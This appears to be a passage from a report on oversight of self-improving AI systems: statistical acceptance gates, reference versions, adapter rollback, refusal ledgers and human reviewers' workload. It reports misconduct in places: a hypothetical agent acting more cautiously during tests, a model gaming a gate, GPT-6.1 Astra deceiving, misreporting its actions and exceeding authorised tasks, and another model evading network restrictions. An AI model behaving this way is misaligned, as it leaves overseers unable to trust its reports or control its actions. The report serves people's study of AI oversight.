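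A gate can easily avoid false acceptances by rejecting every update, or false rejections by accepting every update. A more useful gate accepts an update only with a mathematical proof that it is an improvement. This also prevents false acceptances, but Moser and colleagues show that it would reject infinitely many real improvements.

Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem, because for any automated gate there is some candidate update that it judges correctly less than two-thirds of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes that candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones.

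The guarantees hold again if the operator limits how long each candidate can run and how many candidates the gate considers. An automated search can then try every candidate and will find one with a better time-limited score whenever one exists. The trick no longer works because the candidate would have to run the whole search, which can't finish within the candidate's own time limit, so it scores 0. But the guarantees cover only the time-limited score, and the four-task example shows how that score can be misleading.

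Moser and colleagues present the theorem as a worst case. It doesn't rule out self-improving systems or useful gates. A new sentence in a support assistant's instructions is very unlikely to contain a simulation of the gate. A milder problem is more plausible, like that of the imaginary CodeBot, which learned to behave more cautiously during tests.

The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person's decision is not the output of a program that always finishes. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. That exclusion doesn't show that human judgement is reliable, since a reviewer who accepted every update would let through all the bad ones. Only studies of real reviewers can show how many bad updates people catch.

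### Which version to compare with

An operator can also miss losses that her test does measure if she compares each candidate with the current version, because small losses add up over many updates. Suppose she tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points on each old skill, as in the earlier examples. Ten updates in a row that each lower the success rate on the same skill by 4 points can all pass, and together they reduce it from 90% to 50%.

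The reviewer could compare every candidate with the first version instead. *When Validation Stops Learning* gives a made-up example in which this fails. A system's success rate on a skill starts at 0.30, rises to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. The last version passes because it is only 4 points below the first, even though it is 64 points below the peak.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss a slow decline. If the success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.26 in sixteen steps of 4 points, every update would pass a check that allows a drop of up to 5 points. Applying the same limit to the drop from the first version would catch the decline at the second update, when the success rate would be 0.82, 8 points below where it started. Checking against both versions would also catch a sudden fall.

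The paper's solution is to keep a *reference version* for each skill, a stored earlier version used to detect losses, and to replace it when the system has clearly improved. As before, the gate accepts a candidate only if the lower end of the range for its difference from the reference is at least −5 points. If the lower end is at least zero, the accepted candidate becomes the new reference, a step called *reference promotion*.

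In the invented history, the version at 0.90 would replace the one at 0.30 as the reference, and the candidate at 0.26 would then be 64 points below it. Promotion would also stop the slow decline. As long as the ranges are correct, the reference never gets worse, so the total loss from the reference can't exceed 5 points, however many updates follow. Promotion needs no extra test runs because the gate has already compared the two versions.

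Promotion protects only improvements that the test can confirm. Suppose the success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and the range for the difference is −2 to +8 points. The gate accepts the candidate but keeps the old reference, so a later update could remove the gain. Several small gains can still add up to a confirmed one, because the gate keeps comparing new candidates with the version at 0.30.

The protection also holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. If the shop starts selling furniture, its reference for damage claims may have little bearing on the claims it now gets. The operator also has to store the references and keep testing against them, and if she drops one to save money, that skill loses its protection. The benefit in practice is unknown. The paper's simulated robot used promotion, but it often performed a task almost perfectly as soon as it learned it, which left little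 room for later improvement.

Promotion also doesn't help when the test leaves something out. In the four-task example, the test score rises after each update, so promotion would replace the original reference with versions that solve fewer tasks. The operator should therefore also keep an early version for the occasional longer test.

### Why a test becomes less informative with use

Even with the right reference, repeated testing gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing and the proposer submits twenty of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. Reusing the same questions also raises the score above what the system would get on new ones, because the gate keeps versions that happen to do well on those questions and later updates build on them. This can happen even if the proposer never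 sees the questions, because the decisions to accept or reject carry information about them.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect with three small Qwen2.5 models. A second model proposed changes to their prompts, and the gate accepted any change that raised the score on the same 40 questions each time. A separate set of 120 questions, which the gate never used, showed whether each accepted change had helped. In runs on school mathematics where no large improvement was available, the gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on average. Between 72% and 100% of them brought no improvement, depending on the model. The smallest model ended 4.9 points less accurate than it started, while the largest showed no overall loss. With only three runs per model, the evidence that the gate accepted useless changes is stronger than the evidence that those changes reduced accuracy.

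ZayxShawn's alternative works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and runs the candidate and the current version on the same questions, ignoring any that both get right or both get wrong. The stake grows by 50% each time only the candidate is right and falls by 50% each time only the current version is right. The gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses, or ten wins with one loss.

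If the candidate is no better, wins are no more likely than losses, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This holds however often the gate checks the stake, so the gate can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

In the same runs, the betting gate accepted fewer than one change per run on average, and accuracy stayed about the same. In other runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. The betting gate accepted only its removal, while the simple gate accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were useless. The betting gate can miss some of the benefit when the improvement is smaller. With a milder instruction, it gained 14 points and the simple gate gained 18.

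The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the betting gate could accept an average of five out of every 100 useless candidates. ZayxShawn's proof doesn't fully cover how reused questions influence which candidates the proposer submits next, although reuse caused little trouble in these experiments.

Testing on new questions is the most direct solution, if the operator can get them. Soni has a rule against adopting a change based on old tests alone. A larger fixed test helps less, because quadrupling the number of questions only halves the random error, and the proposer can keep submitting candidates.

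*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows when an operator can safely reuse one test set. Each candidate must beat the current version on the test by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest gap between measured and true error rates for any version the system might become. With high probability, every accepted update then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. The operator also has to limit the system's complexity, K, because ε grows roughly with √(K/n), where n is the number of test cases. If K is much larger than n, no candidate can beat the current version by the required margin. This approach may suit a system that adjusts a few settings, but it looks impractical for retraining a large language model.

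### Sharing one error allowance across many updates

An operator who wants a limit on the whole series has to divide her tolerance for error among all the attempts. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of ever letting through an update that breaks her requirements. *When Validation Stops Learning* gives attempt number t an allowance of

α(t) = 6δ / (π²t²).

The allowances add up to exactly δ over an endless series of attempts, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets about 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the eighth 0.047%.

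A smaller allowance requires stronger evidence. In the paired test described earlier, showing that an update left an old skill unchanged took 117 pairs of runs at the first attempt, with three comparisons in total. By the same formula, the eighth attempt requires 198 pairs, or 222 if the gate is making ten comparisons because the system has learned more skills.

The number of pairs needed grows slowly with the attempt number. With three comparisons, the formula gives 297 pairs at the hundredth attempt and 386 at the thousandth, so each tenfold increase in the attempt number adds about 90 pairs. Protecting more skills also requires more runs. The eighth attempt, with ten comparisons, takes 4,440 runs, compared with 702 for the first.

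Rejected and deferred candidates use up attempts too. A proposer that submits many weak candidates makes it harder for later good ones to pass, so the operator has a reason to limit submissions. The guarantee also requires new test cases for every attempt, and it doesn't cover skills that nobody tested or conditions that change later.

The evidence has to grow because a stricter gate otherwise accepts fewer good updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe from evidence that doesn't separate the two completely. If δₙ is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step n, the chance that it accepts a safe one is at most

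C · δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the evidence for safe and unsafe updates overlaps, and β is between 0 and 1. If the allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/n², as in the schedule above, the total number of good updates the gate can be expected to accept stays finite, however long it runs. For one assumed degree of overlap, Scrivens calculates what happens over a million steps if the false-acceptance chances add up to no more than 1. The gate would accept at most about 87 good updates, even if almost every candidate was good.

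This limit applies only if the evidence never gets better at separating good updates from bad ones. The paired test avoids it by collecting more pairs, so the operator runs more tests instead of missing improvements. A gate that accepts only updates proven safe also avoids it. Scrivens tried such a gate on an adapter for GPT-2, a small, old language model, and it accepted 35.2% of the safe updates. The claim that the gate accepts no unsafe updates relied on estimated values, so it was not fully proven.

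### Limiting how much behaviour changes

*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) proposes controlling a series of updates with a gate called CABA, which limits how far each update can change existing behaviour. Before each round of training, the operator sets aside some of the new examples as *anchors* and never trains on them. In later rounds, the gate compares how the current version and the candidate respond to those anchors.

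It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/Q(a)),

where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the current version and the candidate give to answer a. D is zero if the two versions respond identically. Suppose a system has to decide whether someone is walking or sitting. If the probability it gives to walking falls from 90% to 80%, D is about 0.037. If it falls to 75%, D is about 0.072. With a limit of 0.05, the first change passes and the second doesn't.

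CABA applies the limit to the anchor that changes most, because an average could hide a large change in one situation. It can also accept part of an update by mixing the old and new weights in steps of 5% and installing the largest share of the update that stays within the limit.

Ariq and Shahid tested the gate on data from smartphone sensors, using a simple model that recognised six activities and learned from five groups of people in turn. They measured forgetting as the average drop from the best accuracy the model had reached on each group.

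| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Accept every update, training on stored examples too | 93.17% | 0.85 |
| CABA with a limit of 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| Never update | 84.42% | 0.00 |

Compared with accepting every update, CABA reduced forgetting by about one point but lowered final accuracy by 4.56 points. That would be a poor tradeoff for most phone apps, though it might be reasonable where losing an old skill is dangerous. The results are averages of three runs with a small model, so they are weak evidence about language models.

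The anchors show only how the model behaves on those examples. To extend the limit to other situations, Ariq and Shahid assume that every situation worth protecting lies within a distance ρ of some anchor, and that D changes by at most L per unit of distance. D then can't exceed 0.05 + Lρ in any of those situations. They didn't estimate L or ρ for the phone data, so the experiment doesn't establish this wider guarantee. Randomly chosen anchors can easily miss rare but dangerous situations.

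Small changes also add up. In the walking example, five updates could lower the probability of walking from 90% to 40% in steps of 10 points. D would stay below the limit of 0.05 for each update, but the system would end up answering "sitting". D between the first and last versions would be about 0.55, eleven times the limit. Ariq and Shahid therefore recommend regular comparisons with a stable reference version. The operator should also replace some anchors over time, because repeated decisions reveal information about them.

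The gate measures change, whether good or bad, so it could block a correction to harmful behaviour as readily as it blocks damage. Ariq and Shahid suggest separately testing whether an update is useful and letting a person authorise explicit exceptions for necessary corrections.

### Requiring evidence of a gain

SEA, a system described by Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, asks whether an update has improved performance. It is a coding agent from JPMorgan Chase that edits its own harness while the underlying model stays fixed. Its gate for harness edits runs the current version and the candidate on the same tasks, then calculates an anytime-valid range for the gain. It accepts the edit if

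(lower end of the range) − ε·W ≥ −(tolerated loss).

W measures how far the edit has shifted the distribution of the agent's scores, and ε sets how much to subtract for that shift. The correction is needed because an agent that edits itself can change the conditions under which the gate evaluates it. The gate records every decision and the allowance it used in a *certificate*, which an operator can check later.

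Sengupta also divides one error allowance, δ, over an unlimited series of tests, and test number k gets δ / (3.39 · k · ln²(k+1)). This share shrinks more slowly than the one in *When Validation Stops Learning*, and by the thousandth test it allows about ten times as much error. Scrivens's proof that the number of accepted improvements must stay finite doesn't cover a schedule that shrinks this slowly. His limit for any fixed number of steps still applies if the evidence doesn't improve.

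The certificates guarantee less than their name suggests. Sengupta takes the statistical methods from published work but doesn't prove that they remain valid when combined and applied to candidates the agent generates itself. The operator has to choose ε without a reliable way to estimate it while the system runs. The gate also compares each edit only with the current version, so a series of tolerated losses could add up unless the operator also keeps a reference version for comparison.

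The experiments don't show whether the gate helps. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 34 of 52 software problems with most of SEA's features on and 29 with them off. But the gate for harness edits was off in both runs, because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the other scheduled features combined. In a separate run with only this gate on, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent worked with the same set-up as in the run that solved 29, but it solved 36. The difference of seven must be due to chance, and it is larger than the gain of five that Sengupta attributes to SEA's other features.

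## What makes an update cheap to reject

When SEA's gate rejected every edit to its harness, the agent kept working with its existing setup. Little was lost except testing time, about 90 minutes a round. An update is much harder to reject if it is already live, comes bundled with an urgent repair, or took months to train. Operators will sometimes accept such an update despite their doubts.

### Where the costs come from

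How easy an update is to reject depends largely on whether it has already taken effect. Reviewers can refuse a candidate before it is released, but once people have started using it, the developer has to roll it back, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

| Cost | Refusal before the update takes effect | Rollback afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computing already spent | Producing and testing the candidate | The same, plus releasing and monitoring it |
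| Reviewer time | Reading the candidate and its test results | Also working out which recent change caused the trouble |
| Delay | Known faults stay until a better candidate passes | The same, plus any interruption during the repair |
| Restoration | None | Reloading the old version and whatever depended on it |
| Harm already done | None from live use | Everything the update did while it was live |
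| Pressure to ship | Deadlines, rivals and money already spent | Also users who have come to like the new version |

Money already spent on computing isn't a good reason to accept an update, because the operator can't get it back either way. But the cost of each candidate matters when she plans. If one candidate in five passes and each costs €100 to produce and test, an accepted update costs €500 on average. At €10,000 per candidate, it costs €50,000, so she will order fewer candidates and find it harder to tell her manager that the latest one was no good.

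The delay from rejecting an update depends on how soon the next candidate is ready. Cursor retrains Composer in about five hours, so rejecting one version sets the company back by less than a day. A firm that retrains once a year must either keep the old version, with its faults, for much longer or accept the new version's faults.

### Small changes and an untouched current version

If a proposer edits the live system and asks for approval afterwards, the operator has to roll the change back to refuse it. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping candidate updates in separate copies of the system until the operator has assessed them. If nothing takes effect without approval, the operator can then keep the current version running by doing nothing.

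Splitting an update into parts with separate gates also helps, because rejecting one part doesn't block the others. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that revises an agent's written instructions, skills and memories while the model stays fixed. The paper compares a separate gate for each group of tasks with one gate for all of them. Suppose there are five groups, and each group's update has an 80% chance of passing, independently of the others. With separate gates, an average of 80% of the groups improve each round. With a single gate, all five updates must pass for any group to improve, which happens in about 33% of rounds (0.8⁵).

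The cause of a fault is also easier to find when less has changed. *Mi-Memory* (2026) describes a memory system for personal assistants that lets automation change only a limited set of memory policies, inside a framework that automation can't edit. The system records each candidate, the gate's decision and how to reverse the change. A lighter version keeps memories as ordinary text files under Git, a version-control program, so an engineer can compare old and new wording line by line. The paper presents this version only as a test of feasibility.

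Small updates can still cause problems when combined. One new instruction might have the shop's assistant refund damage claims under €50 without a photograph, and another might have it treat each item in an order as a separate claim. Each could pass review alone, but together they would let a customer claim €400 for a box of ten glasses at €40 each without photographing any damage. The operator therefore has to test the combined system too, and she has more decisions to make than if she received the updates as one bundle.

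### Which check to run first

Most refusals should happen early, before the operator has spent much on the candidate. Suppose a 1-minute check rejects 30% of candidates and a 60-minute check rejects 50%. If the short check comes first, only the 70% that pass it go on to the long one, and the average time per candidate is

1 + 0.7 × 60 = 43 minutes.

In the reverse order, every candidate takes the long check and half go on to the short one:

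60 + 0.5 × 1 = 60.5 minutes.

Over 100 candidates, the better order saves about 29 hours. The same candidates pass in either order, provided that the order doesn't change the result of any check.

More generally, let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of two checks and r₁ and r₂ the shares of candidates they reject when run first. Check 1 should come first if

c₁ + (1 − r₁)·c₂ < c₂ + (1 − r₂)·c₁,

which simplifies to c₁/r₁ < c₂/r₂. The operator should start with the check that costs less per rejection. Here the short check costs 3.3 minutes per rejection and the long one 120, so the short check should come first even if it rejected only 1% of candidates.

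A candidate that passes both checks takes 61 minutes in either order, so the better order saves time only on rejected candidates. An operator could run both checks at once and finish in 60 minutes, but she would then have to run both on every candidate. If one of the checks is a person reading the change, she should compare costs in money instead of minutes. If she runs the checks in sequence, she doesn't learn how a candidate that fails the first would have done on the second. She could learn some of this by running both checks on a random sample of rejected candidates.

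Some useful checks don't require running the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) applies two such checks to downloaded adapters. The adapter's declared base model must exactly match the model it will be attached to, and the adapter must change the weights by more than a trivial amount. Of 80 randomly chosen public adapters, only 7.5% passed. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had Llama 3 as its base, and another changed the weights so little that it had no effect. These checks can't show that an adapter is safe, since one with a hidden backdoor could pass both.

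### How adapters make restoration easy

An operator can keep an adapter in a small file, separate from the model's original weights. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the block's roughly 16.8 million. If an update is a new adapter, the operator can undo it by loading the old adapter's file.

Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026) use such a design in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*. A frozen model with 2 billion weights, fitted with a small adapter, turns a manager's written instructions for a computing network into settings for a conventional control program. For example, the manager might cap how much data can move into the cloud. A candidate adapter can replace the active one only if it still handles the kinds of instruction the active one has learned.

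Simulations show why that condition matters. When Li and colleagues trained the adapter on new kinds of instruction without protection, it lost 23% to 26% of its earlier gain over the default settings. It lost 67% to 70% when conditions such as prices and workloads changed but the wording of the instructions didn't. Training on stored examples as well kept the loss to 7% or less. These preliminary results suggest what an operator loses if she overwrites an adapter. If she keeps the old file, she can recover whatever the new adapter lost.

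She also has to keep the base model each adapter was trained for. An adapter trained for one version can work poorly on the next, as the Llama 3 adapter did on Llama 3.1. If the developer of a rented model replaces it, an old adapter may be useless.

### What merging takes away

Operators sometimes merge adapters into the model's weights to combine several skills in one model. In the simplest method, known as naive merging, they add each adapter's full change to the original weights W₀:

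W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄.

Aharon and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four adapters that had passed their checks, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points to 60.3% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and by 18.3 points to 44.5% on HumanEval, which contains 164 programming problems.

Scaled merging, which adds only half of each change, did much less damage. The model's GSM8K score barely changed, from 70.7% before merging to 70.5% after, but its HumanEval score fell from 62.8% to 56.1%, a loss of 11 problems out of 164. The GSM8K result is also less impressive than it sounds, because none of the four adapters had improved that score on its own, so merging them could not reasonably be expected to improve it.

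A poor score after merging doesn't identify the adapter responsible. When the researchers reran the naive merge with the adapter made for Llama 3 included, the loss on GSM8K rose from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Someone who saw only the merged model might have blamed the merging method or the wrong adapter.

Removing one adapter from the merged model is harder than detaching a separate file. If the merge simply added the adapters' changes together, the operator could subtract one adapter's change, provided she still had the exact file and nobody had trained the merged model further. Some other methods trim small changes and resolve conflicts between adapters, so each adapter's contribution depends on the rest. With those methods, she would have to start again from the original weights and merge the remaining three. In both cases, the resulting combination would be untested.

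She can avoid much of this by keeping the original weights and the separate adapters, and treating the merged model as a disposable copy. If she also keeps the previous merged model, she can restore it by swapping files. However, that file takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and restoring it removes every adapter added since.

### Why the gate should come before rollback

If restoring an old version is easy, an operator might skip the gate, install every update and remove the ones that go wrong. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with gating on a simulated two-armed robot learning to put a peg in a hole. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each 13-round training run, the researchers replaced the new candidate with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights.

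They tried three policies, with four runs of each:

- The gate ran the candidate and the current version 30 times each, and accepted the candidate if its average score was no more than 10% lower. The score gave credit for partial progress because the robot rarely completed the task.
- The rollback policy installed every candidate, then restored the previous version if the live score fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.
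- The third policy installed every candidate and never restored anything.

The gate rejected all twelve damaged versions. This was almost certain, because the researchers had chosen enough noise to lower the score by well more than the 10% limit, and the measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%. The gate also rejected an average of 22.5% of the candidates without added noise, from none in two runs to 40% and 50% in the others. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a robot worse.

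Rollback caught all three damaged versions in each of three runs. It caught none in the fourth, where the live score fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the 15% that the policy tolerated. It never restored a version without cause. Overall it caught nine of twelve damaged versions (75%), but all the misses came from one run, so the experiment provides closer to four observations than twelve.

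Even when rollback worked, the robot had already used the damaged version. Under this policy, the score fell by an average of 17.6% in the rounds when damaged versions went live. With no gate or rollback, it fell by 14.5%, and further training usually repaired the damage after about one more round. A bad round in a simulator only lowers the score, but a real robot might have broken something.

Qin and colleagues conclude that operators should use both a gate and rollback, with the gate first. Rollback is useful because some failures appear only in live conditions that the gate's tests leave out. The experiment didn't include a run with both, so it can't show how much rollback would add. With these limits, rollback might add little when live conditions match the tests, because a loss small enough to pass the gate would usually also be too small to trigger a rollback.

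Slow drift could get past both the gate and the comparison with recent scores. If the score fell by 5% every round, each candidate would pass the gate, and the live score would always be less than 10% below the median of the last three rounds. The operator would therefore still need a stored reference version.

### Keeping a record of refusals

A refusal is worth more if it stops the proposer from suggesting the same thing again. GUARD keeps a ledger of rejected edits for this purpose. Its gate compares a candidate's average score across the tasks with the current version's, and accepts the candidate only if

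average score of candidate − average score of current version > H,

where H is the total loss on the tasks that got worse, divided by the number of tasks. Gains therefore have to be more than twice as large as losses. Suppose there are ten tasks, and an edit gains 80 points in total on some of them. If it loses 30 points on one of the others, the average rises by 5 and H is 3, so it passes. If it loses 50, the average rises by only 3 and H is 5, so it fails.

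When an edit fails because it harmed a small number of tasks, the system can try once to narrow it by adding a condition for when it applies. If the narrower edit also fails, GUARD logs the refusal. In later rounds, the proposer sees up to 12 or 40 logged refusals, depending on the set-up. GUARD never runs a rejected candidate again, but the proposer can submit a version with a narrower condition. In the shop's case, a refused rule about refunds without photographs could come back as one that applies only to glassware under €20.

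The gate seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested GUARD on 236 tasks from five kinds of office work, including calendars, IT support and human resources. Average accuracy was 65.8% without any updates, 66.5% with GUARD and 56.1% with GUARD's gate removed. So in this test, the gate prevented a loss in accuracy much larger than the gain from GUARD as a whole. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove the ledger alone in their main component tests, so its contribution is unknown.

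A ledger can also block good ideas. The head of support might refuse the refund sentence in March because too many customers would make false claims. If the courier starts photographing every parcel on delivery in June, the sentence becomes reasonable, but a proposer that treats the March refusal as permanent would never suggest it again.

The gate's mistakes can last in the same way. In the simulated credit pipeline described earlier, a gate that used outdated labels rejected the exactly correct program 470 times. A ledger would have recorded that program as a bad idea, and the entry would have remained even after the labels were corrected.

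Each record of a rejected update should include the exact candidate, the reason for refusing it, the versions of the system and tests, and any conditions the decision relied on. When one of these changes, the operator can reopen the case, but she should still count each retest of an unchanged candidate as a new attempt against the error allowance for the whole series.

### What a rollback leaves behind

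Restoring the shop's earlier instructions didn't get its money back, and other systems can do much more lasting harm. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power grid. If a new control policy starts a chain of failures, putting the old policy back doesn't stop the failures or restore power.

Later updates may also depend on the bad one. Suppose the shop accepts the refund sentence on Monday and another instruction on Wednesday: *after a refund without a photograph, offer a replacement at half price*. If the head of support restores Monday morning's version, she loses everything else the shop approved that week. If she removes only the refund sentence, the second instruction refers to a policy that no longer exists. She needs a record of which updates build on which, so she can find the second instruction and decide what to do with it.

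The dependencies aren't always so easy to see. An agent might save an unsafe shortcut as a skill, and a developer might then train a new model on the agent's work. Deleting the skill wouldn't remove the shortcut from the new model. Gong and colleagues recommend tracing everything that derives from a bad update, then quarantining or retesting it. They also want records to show whether each derived system passed a test or was never tested, because otherwise both kinds would appear to have no known fault.

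Data can spread beyond the operator's control. If an update caused an assistant to send customer records to an outside service, a rollback would stop further transfers but wouldn't delete the copies, and the operator may not know who has them.

People also rely on what a system told them. A customer who read on Tuesday that no photograph was necessary may have thrown the broken vase away by Thursday, when the shop restores the old rule. The fair solution is probably to honour Tuesday's promise, so the shop will still be paying claims made under the update after removing it. Staff who changed their routines to suit the new version will need time to change back.

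Restoring an old version may not return even the software fully to its earlier state. In the robot experiment, restoring an old skill did not reset its record of past scores, so the restored skill could still be compared with a version no longer in use. Qin and colleagues also point out that a learned skill depends on its surroundings. An old version that once worked well may fail if someone has since moved the shelves.

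A good test score after a rollback is weak evidence of recovery. Gong and colleagues propose an experiment to find out what harm remains. Researchers introduce a known fault, let the system learn from it, and then remove the source while keeping what the system learned. They test for remaining harm before repairing anything. After the repair, they let the system learn again and check whether the fault returns.

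### Refusing a finished model: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI, as both developer and operator, rejected an update that was much more expensive than an adapter. The update was GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

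The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) reports that it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to balance getting an agent to push through obstacles with keeping it within its permitted limits. An operator who stores changes in separate adapters can sometimes keep one and drop another. OpenAI had a single set of weights that contained both the greater persistence and the tendency to overstep, so rejecting the model meant losing the persistence too, for now.

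Rejecting the update was still less disruptive than a rollback would have been. GPT-6 Astra was already available, so users kept a working model, and OpenAI didn't have to withdraw a product they had built into their work. Some of the training may also remain useful, because OpenAI expects to use the unreleased model as a basis for further reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and for later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Models built on it could inherit its problems, so OpenAI's plan to investigate the causes matters as much as its decision not to release it.

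The decision was separate from OpenAI's pause in training that month. The pause came after a different model got around its network restrictions (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026).

None of these reports gives the cost of training GPT-6.1 Astra or of missing the October launch. The case shows that a company can refuse a finished model just before a planned release, but one public refusal is weak evidence of how often companies give in to the pressure to release.

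Developers could make an update cheaper to reject by testing saved versions during training. If a serious problem appears a tenth of the way through a run, stopping there saves 90% of the computing. Shao and colleagues tested self-training models every ten steps and found that safety fell gradually, the kind of decline such checks could catch early. If a problem appeared only near the end, rejecting the update would still waste most of the computing.

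## How well people review updates, and how many they can handle

A gate that requires a person's decision can work only as fast as that person can review updates. Suppose the online shop grows and its proposer now drafts 40 updates a day. The head of support, who is the deploying organisation's operator, needs 15 minutes to review each one, which adds up to 10 hours of work a day. If she spends an entire 8-hour day reviewing, she gets through 32 and leaves 8. After 20 working days she has a backlog of 160, which would take her a full working week to clear even if no new updates arrived.

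The reviewer can keep up by cutting each review to 12 minutes, approving updates in bundles, or letting 8 a day through unread. Bundling brings back the problem that small updates were meant to solve. Adding a second reviewer or producing fewer updates would protect the gate better. But her manager will notice an extra salary or a missing improvement at once, while nobody notices shorter reviews until something goes wrong.

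### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By the researchers' main estimate, AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, so it explains only part of the rise.

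The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

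Throughout the study, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and late in the study the company began approving some pull requests automatically. These are the same three shortcuts that were open to the head of support.

Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, which made it an unusually favourable place to try this.

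A pull request resembles a candidate update because in both, one party proposes a lasting change and another accepts or refuses it. But new code is usually easier to judge by reading than a new instruction or new weights, so the findings about workload probably apply to learning systems better than the findings about quality do.

### Reviewers become more lenient

Reviewers may also approve more and comment less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their records to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of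 human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

Reviewers may have checked the code less closely because the agents got better and deserved more trust. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time, so they can't rule this out. They think habit is more likely, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument isn't decisive, since it can be sensible to check a reliable source less closely. Either way, the danger for an approval gate is that a reviewer who has relaxed after a hundred good updates is less likely to catch the first bad one.

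Other evidence suggests that people who review AI-written code examine it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But many changes may not be reviewed at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61%, although someone may have looked without leaving a comment.

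### Automation bias

People sometimes accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the evidence to see that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this tendency, *automation bias*, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It notes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

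Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested one possible cause, the effort of disagreeing. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but they had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

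The people with the extra work rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. This supports making refusal easy, since an operator who must write a better version before refusing an update will probably refuse less often. But the effect was small. The same people also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already trying and the task was hard. A bad update to a support assistant is usually more like the second kind of error. For example, a reviewer has to know the business to see that a refund rule will attract fraud, whereas anyone can spot a misspelt product name.

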